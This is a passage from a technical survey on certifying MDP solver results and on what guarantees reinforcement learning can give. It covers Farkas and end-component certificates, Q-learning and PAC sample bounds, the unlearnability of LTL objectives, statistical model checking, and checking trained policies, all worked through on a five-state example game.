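A Farkas certificate can also help explain a result. If it proves a lower bound on a probability, the states with non-zero entries form a smaller system that guarantees the same bound. In the five-state game, for example, I, B and the goal are enough to show that some strategy wins with probability at least 0.5, so T is not needed. Funke and colleagues proved that finding the smallest such system is NP-complete even for Markov chains without loops.

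Their method assumes that every strategy eventually reaches the goal or failure with probability 1. Most models with end components don't satisfy this assumption, so a program has to collapse the end components first. Earlier experiments found bugs in this step. Ranks avoid the problem because they let the checker work on the original MDP.

### Requirements on whole runs

For LTL requirements, the solver must find the end components in which a run can satisfy the formula. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) certify this step as well, and they allow several requirements at once.

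To prove that a set of states is an end component, the certificate uses one chosen state in the set and two numbers for each other state, which bound its distance to and from the chosen state. A third ranking proves that no component could be larger. After the program merges each component into a single state, every remaining action must have some chance of leading to a lower rank, so those actions cannot keep a run among the merged states. In the five-state game, I and B form one component. The merged state can have rank 2, T rank 1, and the two final states rank 0.

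On 167 models, these certificates added less than 25 per cent to the running time in about 88 per cent of cases. The exceptions had more than 15 million states or very many end components, and some took almost twice as long or ran out of time.

The complete certificate combines this with a Farkas certificate for reaching the right components. If a requirement does not hold, the tool certifies its negation. For many of 165 test problems, certification at most doubled the running time, though a few took far longer. The certificates grow linearly with the size of the product MDP but exponentially with the number of requirements. Baier and colleagues show that the absence of a suitable end component does not always have a short certificate unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

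On 72 plain reachability problems, the fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues were faster to compute than Farkas certificates, because the Farkas method has to calculate the flow after policy iteration finishes. Fixed-point certificates are the better choice for a single reachability requirement, and Farkas certificates are the ones to use for several. For LTL, the certificate doesn't cover the translation of the formula into an automaton, so the user must still trust the program that did it.

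### Proving the solver correct instead

The verified interval iteration of Kohlen and colleagues makes a certificate unnecessary for the part it covers. Earlier verified MDP solvers used exact arithmetic and could not compete with ordinary tools. This solver can compete with them, even on models much larger than the size at which certificate generation usually runs out of time. The comparison with certificate generation is somewhat tilted in its favor, because its times exclude building the model, while those of Chatterjee and colleagues include it.

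Its weak points resemble those of the certificate checker. Unverified code converts mcsta's fractions to floating-point bounds, and the theorem no longer applies if the parser produces a malformed MDP. mcsta already uses verified code to find end components, but not yet to collapse them.

Kohlen and colleagues say that certificates let developers keep improving a solver without redoing any proofs, but they doubt that checking can ever be very fast, because the checker needs the whole model as input. While a verified solver protects those who run it, a regulator or customer who has never seen the solver can use a certificate to check the result, provided that they have the model.

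### From one strategy to many

Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, study games in which a controller faces both chance and an opponent and tries to meet requirements on infinite runs. Their certificates describe a large set of strategies that all meet these requirements with at least a given probability, so the controller can switch between them while running.

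In one of their examples, a robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability and has to reach a factory. From each location it can take a safe path or a risky one, on which it gets stuck half the time. If it must succeed with probability at least 0.75, it can take the risky path from one location but not both, so whether an action is acceptable at the first location depends on the plan for the second. Assigning each location a promised probability of success in advance removes this dependence. If the promise is 1 at the first location and 0.5 at the second, the robot must take the safe path from the first and can take either path from the second.

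The certificates use such numbers to bound the probability of leaving a safe region, and add rules for behaviour inside the region, such as "take this action only finitely often". The bound relies on the same kind of inequality between a state and its successors as the reachability certificates. For infinite models, this inequality defines a supermartingale. The certificates don't describe every strategy that meets the requirement, and the existing tool is a proof of concept.

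## What reinforcement learning can and cannot promise

Sound solvers and certificates both need the transition table. For learners that have only samples, most theorems cover finite MDPs with discounted rewards.

### Q-learning in the limit

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The number estimates the discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. When the learner takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it changes this one entry:

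$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. The formula is a Bellman update that uses one observed successor instead of the average over all successors, so it needs no transition probabilities.

In the five-state game, the effect of the reward spreads backwards from the goal one step at a time. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.95, a learning rate of 0.5 and a table that starts with all zeros, $Q(T,t)$ rises to 0.5 the first time t leads from T to the goal. The next time t leads from I to T, $Q(I,t)$ rises to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.24.

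Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the true values with probability 1. Their theorem requires a finite table, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The learner must also keep updating every entry forever, so a learner that stops trying t in state I after a run of bad luck violates this condition. For each entry, the learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as they do with a rate of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update. If the rates shrink too fast, the estimates can stall before they reach the true values, and if they don't shrink enough, random noise keeps moving the estimates around.

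### How many samples are enough

Convergence in the limit doesn't tell anyone when to stop training. PAC guarantees do, because they come with a number of samples.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the current bound for a simple method. A program samples every action in every state equally often, treats the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP, for example by policy iteration. This requires a simulator that can start from any state. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the resulting strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state, after about

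$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in total. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the formula leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors. Its parts have the following meanings:

- $SA$ is the number of state-action pairs. Each pair needs its own samples because, without further assumptions, data about one pair contains no information about any other.
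- $1/\varepsilon^2$ is the usual price of statistical accuracy. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples.
- $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 20 for a discount factor of 0.95 and 1,000 for 0.999. Two of the three powers reflect the size of the rewards, because a total can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a fixed $\varepsilon$ is then a smaller fraction of it. The third power remains even if $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of that maximum.
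- $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm, so confidence is cheap. Reducing the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million at most roughly triples the number of samples.

The five-state game has seven state-action pairs. With a discount factor of 0.95, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is accurate enough to single out "always t", since every other memoryless deterministic strategy loses more than 0.06 from some state. The formula gives 7 × 8,000 × 400, or about 22 million samples. The game needs far fewer, because the bound has to cover the hardest MDP of its size. For those MDPs, Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can do substantially better. The bound also improves greatly on early results. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020), the first analysis of a version of Q-learning, by Kearns and Singh, gave a bound that grew with the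 seventh power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than the third. At 0.95, the seventh power is 160,000 times the third.

Ordinary Q-learning needs an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in samples, even if the simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in each round. Chen and colleagues use an MDP with four states and two actions to show that this factor is unavoidable for the usual learning rates. A common explanation is that Q-learning overestimates values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. Q-learning takes such a maximum in every update and passes the error on to earlier states.

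A strategy's loss can also be much larger than the errors in the table it is based on. The Q-learning bound ensures that every entry of the table is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. A strategy that picks the largest entry in each state can then choose an action up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best at every step, so its total loss can be as large as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.95, entries accurate to within 0.01 guarantee only that the strategy is within 0.4 of the best.

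### Learning from a single run

Many learners can't start from an arbitrary state. They follow one long run and update only the state-action pair they have just visited. For Q-learning here, the theorem assumes that a fixed strategy generates the run and keeps returning to every pair. The bound then has $1/\mu_{\min}$ in place of the number of pairs, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. The bound also has a second term for the time it takes until the run's starting point has little effect on which pairs it visits.

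In the five-state game, a learner that tosses a coin for every choice and starts again in I when the game ends spends about one step in 37 in state T. If t led from I to T with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would spend only one step in 3,500 there, and the bound would grow accordingly. Someone who doesn't know the transition probabilities doesn't know $\mu_{\min}$ either, so they can't calculate the required number of steps in advance.

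Better exploration solves this problem. Chen and colleagues report that algorithms which build a model and seek out poorly understood actions achieve the optimal rate even when they must reach each state through their own actions. Their guarantees don't depend on how rare any transition is. With a discount factor of 0.95, an event that takes thousands of steps to happen contributes almost nothing to the total, so the learner can miss it and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

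### What a neural network changes

The theorems so far assume a table in which each update changes only one entry. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network. All states share the network's weights, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

Value estimates can diverge when states share a parameter. Suppose a learner stores a single number $w$ and uses $w$ as the value of one state and $2w$ as the value of the next. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, an update of the first state moves its value from $w$ towards 0.95 × $2w$ = $1.9w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ grows by 9 per cent. The value of the second state grows with it, which raises the target for the next update. If the learner updates the first state much more often than the second, $w$ grows without limit. If the learner stored the two values separately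 in a table, the first would settle at 0.95 times the second.

Deep RL also violates the conditions on visits. The number of possible 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images with 256 shades has about 17,000 digits, so a learner that sees such images will never visit most of its possible states once, let alone infinitely often. The strategy that collects the data usually changes as the network learns, but the bound for a single run assumes that it stays fixed.

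The theorems for tables don't guarantee the performance of a trained network, though it may still perform well. Some theorems go beyond tables, but they need other assumptions. Wang, Yan and Fan (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model*, study MDPs whose transition probabilities are linear in $K$ known features of each state and action. The number of samples needed then grows with $K$ instead of $SA$. A neural network has to learn its own features, and usually nobody knows whether the real transitions are linear in them.

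### What discounting does to the game

With reward 1 at the goal of the five-state game, "always t" has a higher discounted value than "always b" at a discount factor of 0.95 but a lower one at 0.9, as the earlier comparison of formulas and rewards showed. For some discount factors in between, a third strategy, which plays t in I and b in B, is better than both:

| | b in I, b in B | t in I, b in B | t in I, t in B |
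|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value at discount 0.90 | **0.405** | 0.379 | 0.369 |
| Value at discount 0.92 | 0.423 | **0.439** | 0.433 |
| Value at discount 0.95 | 0.451 | 0.557 | **0.565** |

The best strategy changes twice as the discount factor rises. If the player uses b in B, then b in I is worth $0.5\gamma^2$, while t in I is worth

$$\frac{0.08\gamma^2 + 0.01\gamma^3}{1-0.9\gamma}.$$

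The two are equal at $\gamma = 21/23$, or about 0.913. Below this point, the quick route is best and the optimal strategy fails half the time. Above it, t is the better action in I. In B, returning to I is better than gambling only if I is worth more than 0.5, which happens when $\gamma$ is above about 0.937. The optimal strategy wins with probability 0.9 when $\gamma$ is between about 0.913 and 0.937, and with probability 1 when it is higher.

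Choosing a discount factor of 0.999 to be cautious works here only because t leads from I to T with probability 0.1. If this probability were 0.001, both changes would happen at about 0.9992, and 0.999 would still select the strategy that fails half the time. A safe discount factor therefore depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. A higher discount factor also makes learning harder, since going from 0.937 to 0.9992 multiplies $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ by about half a million.

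Choosing rewards more carefully can't solve the problem in general. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal or near-optimal strategies for every unknown MDP.

### Two MDPs that look the same

A learner that avoids rewards and aims directly at the reachability probability, or at another LTL requirement, can have a PAC guarantee only for some requirements. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that an LTL requirement is PAC-learnable exactly when there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has either satisfied or violated it. PAC-learnable here means that the guarantee holds in every finite MDP and that the number of samples depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

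"The robot reaches the door within 100 steps" passes this test. "The robot eventually reaches the door" doesn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive later. "The robot never falls down the stairs" also fails, because a robot that has been safe for a million steps may still fall.

The proof uses two MDPs that are almost identical. Both have a starting state g, a goal h and a dead end q, and in g the learner can choose between two actions:

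| | Action 1 in g | Action 2 in g |
|---|---|---|
| First MDP | h with probability $p$, otherwise stay in g | q with probability $p$, otherwise stay in g |
| Second MDP | q with probability $p$, otherwise stay in g | h with probability $p$, otherwise stay in g |

In each MDP, repeating one action reaches the goal with probability 1, however small $p$ is, and repeating the other reaches the dead end with probability 1.

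Suppose a learner takes $N$ samples and never sees a transition out of g. The data would be the same in either MDP, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in. Every run eventually leaves g, and the action a strategy takes at that moment leads to the goal in exactly one of the two MDPs. The strategy's success probabilities in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5, and no strategy is near-optimal in both. Given such data, the learner returns a near-optimal strategy with probability at most 1/2 in at least one of the MDPs.

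The probability of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$. In one of the two MDPs, the learner thus fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, which for small $p$ is about $\ln(1/(2\delta))/p$.

If $p$ is one in 100 million, a million samples have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the difference, so the learner does little better than a coin toss in at least one of the MDPs. To succeed 95 per cent of the time in both, it needs at least 230 million samples. If $p$ is a hundred times smaller, it needs 23 billion. Since $p$ can be as small as we like while the MDP keeps its three states and two actions, no formula in $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the MDP can give a sufficient number of samples. This holds however the learner explores, even if it has a simulator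 that can start from any state.

This argument does not apply to discounted rewards, because the mistake barely changes the discounted value. With $p$ at one in 100 million and a discount factor of 0.95, the perfect strategy has a discounted value of about 0.0000002 and the worst has 0. A learner that picks the wrong action is still within any reasonable $\varepsilon$ of the best, so its PAC guarantee holds even though its strategy never reaches the goal. A deadline of 100 steps has the same effect, because even the best strategy then succeeds only about once in a million attempts.

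### From reachability to every other requirement

Yang and colleagues extend the proof to all other LTL requirements that no fixed number of steps can decide. For each of these, there is a run whose outcome can still change at any later time. For example, a run that hasn't reached the door can still reach it. They build a pair of MDPs around such a run. While the learner stays in the starting region, it repeats the part of the run that leaves the outcome open. One exit leads to a future that satisfies the requirement, and the other to one that violates it. Choosing the right exit is then the same problem as reaching h.

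The converse is easier. If $H$ steps are always enough to decide whether the requirement holds, a program can run the requirement's automaton alongside the MDP and give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. The learner then maximises the undiscounted total reward over $H$ steps, a problem for which PAC algorithms already existed. Long formulas can have huge automata, so this can take a lot of computation.

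In concurrent work, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the whole class of safety requirements. Proving this takes only one unlearnable safety requirement. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is stronger because it classifies each formula separately as learnable or not.

### What the experiments found

To see whether existing algorithms behave as the theorem predicts, Yang and colleagues tested 15 that learn from LTL requirements. These combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three learning methods, including ordinary Q-learning. One of the test problems was an MDP of the kind shown above. They varied $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and the number of samples between 10 and 100,000, repeated the training many times for each setting, and measured how often the result was within 0.1 of the best.

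For every value of $p$, this share rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. When $p$ was smaller, the rise took more samples. A second problem, in which a robot crosses a grid with traps and its moves often fail, gave similar results.

The lower bound that Yang and colleagues prove on the required number of samples grows in proportion to $1/p$, although they loosely describe the growth as exponential. For a 90 per cent success rate, the bound is 16 samples at $p = 0.1$ and 1,609 at $p = 0.001$. In practice, a user doesn't know $p$ and so can't tell which curve applies. All 15 algorithms can learn the right action in this MDP, but the user can't tell from the size of the data alone whether an algorithm has done so.

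### Rewards built from a formula

Several groups had already developed methods that turn an LTL formula into rewards and pass these to an ordinary learner. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) traces their history in an appendix. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed the idea for learners without a model, using Rabin automata. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found MDPs for which this translation was wrong and published a corrected one based on a different type of automaton. In 2020, Bozkurt and colleagues published a version that gives rewards more often, which makes learning easier.

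The version by Bozkurt and colleagues uses two discount factors. When the automaton is in an accepting state, the learner earns $1-\gamma_1$ and the program discounts all later rewards by $\gamma_1$. In all other states, the learner earns nothing and the program discounts later rewards by $\gamma_2$. A run that stays in accepting states forever earns a total of 1. As the two factors approach 1 in a suitable way, the strategy with the highest expected reward becomes the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

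In the five-state game, the accepting state is the goal, and a player who enters it stays there. A run that arrives after $k$ steps therefore earns $\gamma_2^k$, the same as the plain discounted reward with factor $\gamma_2$, so the optimal strategy again changes at 0.913 and 0.937. Above the second value, the translated reward gives the right strategy. Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues proved that such a critical setting exists in general, but it depends on the transition probabilities. A user can therefore choose a setting and get a PAC guarantee for the translated reward without knowing whether that reward matches the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still calls the choice of a reward that leads to optimal satisfaction of an LTL formula "a crucial obstacle".

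### Requirements that change only a little

Yang and colleagues (2023) studied more generally which objectives a program can learn with a PAC guarantee. An objective here is any rule that scores each infinite run. The rule is continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number of steps $H$ after which the rest of the run can change the score by at most $\varepsilon$. For the discounted goal reward with factor 0.95, 90 steps determine the score to within 0.01. For "eventually reach the goal", no number of steps is enough, because a run that has not yet reached the goal may still reach it later, which changes the score from 0 to 1.

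Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable. They reduce the problem to one with a fixed deadline by ending each run after $H$ steps and giving its score as a reward at the end. To handle any scoring rule, they treat the whole history as the state. With 5 states, 2 actions and 90 steps, there are about $10^{90}$ histories, so the construction isn't a practical algorithm, though it does prove that a finite bound exists. Their definition of PAC-learnability requires only a finite number of samples, whereas the 2021 definition required a polynomial number.

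An objective can be learnable without being continuous. Yang and colleagues give an example that scores 0 for one specific infinite pattern and 1 for everything else. In a finite MDP, a memoryless strategy has no chance of producing that pattern, so every such strategy is optimal and there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that is learnable for a similar reason.

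The theorem covers the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues and also geometric LTL, a variant of LTL by Littman and colleagues. In this logic, each "eventually" or "always" has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, so "eventually reach the goal" means reaching it before the operator expires. An expiry probability of 0.05 per step has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95. In the five-state game, the optimal strategy under geometric LTL can therefore fail when the expiry probability is above about 0.063, and it fails half the time when that probability is above about 0.087.

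Continuous objectives suit tasks in which late success is worth less than early success. For a requirement such as "never collide", they replace the original question with a different one whose answer can be learned. How far the two answers differ depends on the unknown MDP.

### Reaching the optimum without knowing when

Another response is to keep the original requirement but accept a weaker guarantee than PAC. Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm for reachability that works in stages. The difficulty in the two MDPs came from an unknown small probability, so in stage $k$ the algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below $1/2^k$. It then runs enough simulations to ensure that, if the assumption holds, the strategy from this stage is within $1/2^k$ of the best with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$. It finds the strategy by computing lower and upper bounds, as interval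 iteration does, and collapsing end components.

In the five-state game, the smallest transition probability is 0.1, so the guess is right from stage 4 onwards. The best strategy reaches the goal with probability 1, and the next best memoryless deterministic strategy reaches it with probability 0.9. From stage 4, the permitted error is at most 1/16, which is smaller than this gap, so any memoryless deterministic strategy within this error of the best must be optimal. The failure probabilities of all stages from 4 onwards add up to 1/8, and those from stage 11 onwards to about 0.001. Because these sums shrink towards 0, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and every strategy the algorithm returns after some point is optimal.

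This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the algorithm gives no sign that it has reached this point. In the two MDPs with $p$ at one in 100 million, the guess first becomes right in stage 27, and a user who stops after stage 20 has no warning that it is still wrong. In tests on standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal strategies quickly, which is encouraging for problems without very rare transitions.

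Other recent results make different compromises. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove convergence for all LTL requirements. Their method solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, but they didn't implement it. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee about regret, which is a learner's total loss compared with an optimal strategy, but the learner may still return non-optimal strategies infinitely often. Full PAC guarantees are possible if the user knows something about the MDP beforehand, such as its smallest transition probability. Perez and colleagues (2023) instead use the time the process needs to settle into its long-run behaviour, and Svoboda and colleagues (2024) use an expected distance. These quantities are usually unknown in an unknown MDP.

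### The algorithm and the strategy it returned

A PAC theorem describes what happens over many possible training runs. For example, a learner for the five-state game might try t in I twenty times, then return "always t" if it ever reached T and "always b" otherwise. As calculated earlier, it misses T with probability about 12 per cent, so it returns the perfect strategy with probability about 88 per cent.

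After training, the user has one strategy, which wins with probability either 1 or 0.5. The figure of 88 per cent applies to the training procedure, not to that strategy. A company that trains a hundred controllers this way should expect about twelve bad ones, and the theorem doesn't identify them. In this simple case the training record does, because it shows whether the learner ever reached T. In a larger problem, the record of a bad run may look much like that of a good one. By contrast, a bound that a model checker computes for a strategy's induced Markov chain applies to that strategy.

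A near-optimal strategy can also be a poor one. If the best achievable success probability is 0.3, a strategy that succeeds with probability 0.29 is within 0.01 of optimal. Showing that the success probability is at least 0.9 requires an estimate of that probability, with a bound on the estimate's error.

Some learning algorithms do aim at a single answer of this kind. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) uses a form of Q-learning to decide whether any strategy can satisfy a requirement with a probability above a given threshold. The program keeps a lower and an upper estimate for each action, and samples the action with the highest upper estimate because that action might be the best. It continues sampling until either the lower estimate for some action rises above the threshold, in which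 case the answer is yes, or the upper estimates for all actions fall below it, in which case the answer is no.

For example, suppose t in state T reaches the goal in the next step with probability 0.8, and the question is whether that probability is above 0.75. With an error level of 1 per cent, the lower estimate typically passes 0.75 after about a thousand tries. If the threshold were 0.79, this would take about 26,000 tries. If the threshold were exactly 0.8, more data wouldn't settle the question, so Wang and colleagues have to assume that the true probability never equals the threshold. Under this assumption, the program stops with probability 1, but nobody can say in advance how many samples it will take.

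For requirements without a deadline, the method also uses end components, so it needs to know which transitions are possible. That knowledge alone would distinguish the two MDPs in the impossibility proof, without any samples. The error probability may also be higher than stated, because the inequality behind the estimates holds for a number of samples fixed in advance, whereas the program checks its stopping rule repeatedly. Each check is another chance for an unlucky run of samples to produce a wrong answer.

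## Adding guarantees during or after learning

There are three main ways to combine learning with a guarantee. A program can keep bounds on the value while it learns, a model checker can examine the strategy after training, or a filter called a shield can block dangerous actions as the learner proposes them. Each requires some information about the process that ordinary RL does not need.

### Letting simulations choose where to compute

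Suppose we have the full transition table. Interval iteration updates the lower and upper bounds of every state in every round. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* describes a version that borrows from RL and updates only the states that simulated runs visit:

1. Give every action a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Simulate a run from the starting state, always taking an action with the highest upper bound.
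3. Apply Bellman updates to both bounds in the states on the run.
4. Collapse any end components among these states.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the two bounds in the starting state are less than $\varepsilon$ apart.

Step 2 makes progress whether or not the chosen action is good, because a good action's lower bound tends to rise, while the upper bound of any other action falls until another action looks better.

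The choice of which states to update is random, but the updates use the true probabilities, so the final interval is certain, not just likely, to contain the true value. Leaving states unvisited widens the interval only slightly if they are hard to reach. For example, if every strategy has at most a 0.001 chance of entering some huge region, leaving that region's bounds at 0 and 1 widens the initial state's interval by at most 0.001.

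The paper contains no experiments and refers readers to PET, a tool that implements the method. In evaluations of PET, the method had to explore practically every state of some models but was orders of magnitude faster on several families of models.

### Learning the probabilities as well

Reachability is not PAC-learnable from samples alone, but it becomes PAC-learnable if the user knows a positive lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition.

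If an action can lead to a certain successor, the chance that $n$ tries all miss it is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. To make this at most $\delta$, we need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

When $p_{\min} = 0.001$, 4,603 tries are enough to observe a given successor with 99 per cent confidence. In the five-state game, $p_{\min}$ is 0.1 and 44 tries are enough, so a learner that gives up on t in state I after twenty tries stops too early.

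*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses this formula to recognise end components. When simulated runs keep circling among the same states, the program has to lower those states' upper bounds, but the result would be false if it had overlooked a way out. It therefore waits until it has tried, often enough, every action that seems to stay within those states.

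A single mistake can make the answer wrong, so the program divides the permitted probability of error among all actions and their possible successors. An action can have at most $1/p_{\min}$ successors. For seven actions and $p_{\min} = 0.001$, this division raises the number of tries from 4,603 to only about 13,500.

The program also has to estimate the transition probabilities. If an action has led to some successor in a fraction $f$ of $n$ tries, the program uses the cautious estimate

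$$\max\left(0,\; f - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)}{2n}}\right),$$

where $\delta_T$ is the share of the permitted error for this transition. The cautious estimates add up to less than 1. The program treats the missing probability as certain failure when it computes the lower bound, and as certain success when it computes the upper bound.

Ashok and colleagues give an example that works like action b in state B, which wins or loses with equal probability. Suppose five tries produce one win and four losses, and $\delta_T$ is 0.1. The square root is 0.48, so the lower bound on the probability of losing is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on the probability of winning is 0.68. The true probability of 0.5 satisfies both bounds, even though the sample was misleading. After 500 tries with about as many wins as losses, the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

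The algorithm alternates between simulating runs (10,000 at a time in the experiments) and computing bounds from all the data so far. Each round is allowed half the error probability of the round before, so the total stays below $\delta$ however many rounds there are. A user can stop at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### How narrow the intervals get

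The guarantee says nothing about the width of the interval. Ashok and colleagues ran the program for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, some of which include an opponent. They also tried a version that receives the number of possible successors of each action, though not their probabilities. These are some of the final gaps between the bounds:

| Problem | States | Only $p_{\min}$ known | Number of successors also known |
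|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised consensus | 272 | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 |
| FireWire protocol | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 |

A gap of 1 means that half an hour of sampling produced no information. When the program was given only $p_{\min}$, the gap was 1 on five of the 16 problems and fell below 0.1 on six. When it was also given the number of successors of each action, the gap fell below 0.01 on 15 problems. This information helps because, once the program has sampled both successors of an action, it doesn't need thousands more samples to rule out a third.

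Even the weaker results improved greatly on a 2014 algorithm with a similar guarantee, which would have needed between $10^{17}$ and $10^{182{,}517}$ steps on these problems before changing a single bound.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* also corrects errors in the proof of the 2014 algorithm. One lemma falsely stated that the algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal strategy, and the proof applied a statistical inequality for independent events to dependent ones. A 2006 analysis of Q-learning, on which the algorithm was based, contains similar mistakes. The corrected paper adds that nobody has proved that the fast version by Ashok and colleagues always converges. They proved convergence for a slower schedule, but it needs an infeasible number of simulations.

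Later work has made better use of the data. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) replaced the simple statistical methods with sharper ones and needed up to a hundred times fewer samples. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with high probability, are all correct at once, however often the user checks them.

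*Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to expected rewards. It assumes that every strategy eventually reaches a final state and that the possible transitions are known. The learner stores its data as an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Its outputs include the strategy with the best lower bound on expected reward. The learner can also permanently drop actions that have done badly so far. This often gave better strategies after fewer runs, but the PAC guarantee no longer holds, because a dropped action may be the best one.

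The weak point of all these methods is $p_{\min}$. People often know limits on the rates for some systems, such as chemical reactions, and $p_{\min}$ is easy to read off the description of a model in the PRISM language, but for a real robot someone has to assert it. If the user enters 0.001 and the decisive transition really has probability 0.0001, then 4,603 tries miss it 63 per cent of the time, and the program still reports 99 per cent confidence.

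### Checking a strategy after training

Another option is to train a strategy with any RL algorithm and then analyse it with a model checker. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for neural networks that choose actions at random. Their method takes an MDP, the trained network and a PCTL requirement as inputs.

The program begins in the starting state and gets the action probabilities from the network. It adds every action with a positive probability and every state these actions can lead to, then does the same in the new states until there are none left. Next, it combines the action probabilities with the transition probabilities. If the network gives "up" a probability of 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain cell with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to that cell. The result is the induced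 Markov chain, which Storm analyses.

The network can have any size and architecture, because the program uses only the network's output in each state. But its action must depend only on the current state, and the states and actions must be discrete.

Gross and Spieker trained networks on three simplified video games. They compared their method with a faster check that follows only the network's likeliest action in each state:

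| Question | States reached | Probability | Time | States reached, likeliest action only | Probability, likeliest action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken cross the road? | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s | 123 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance: is there a collision within 100 steps? | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s | 625 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber: is there ever a collision? | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 s | 8,192 | 0.0 |

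In the last row, the collision probability is 0.0 if the controller is modified to always take the network's most likely action, and 1.0 if the network is deployed as trained. The most likely actions never cause a collision, but the rarer ones do, and in a game without a time limit even a small risk per level makes an eventual collision certain. Checking only the most likely actions is therefore misleading for the network as trained.

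Building only the states that the strategy can reach saved little here. A network that chooses actions at random gives almost every action some probability, and in all three games it could reach as many states as the MDP has. Building the chain took nearly all the time, since it requires the network's output in every state. Without the network, Storm built and checked each whole MDP in at most two seconds.

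### How far the strategy is from the best

Checking the induced chain gives the strategy's true value in the model, but no information about other strategies. Suppose a learner for the five-state game returns "always b". The induced chain contains I, B and the two final states, and the checker correctly computes the strategy's winning probability as 0.5. The check doesn't reveal the route through T that wins with probability 1, because T isn't in the chain.

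To judge the strategy, we also need the best value for the whole MDP. In Freeway, some strategy crosses safely with probability 1, so the trained network falls 0.3 short. For Avoidance, Gross and Spieker report the highest collision probability but not the lowest, so a reader can't tell whether 0.84 reflects a poor network or a hard game.

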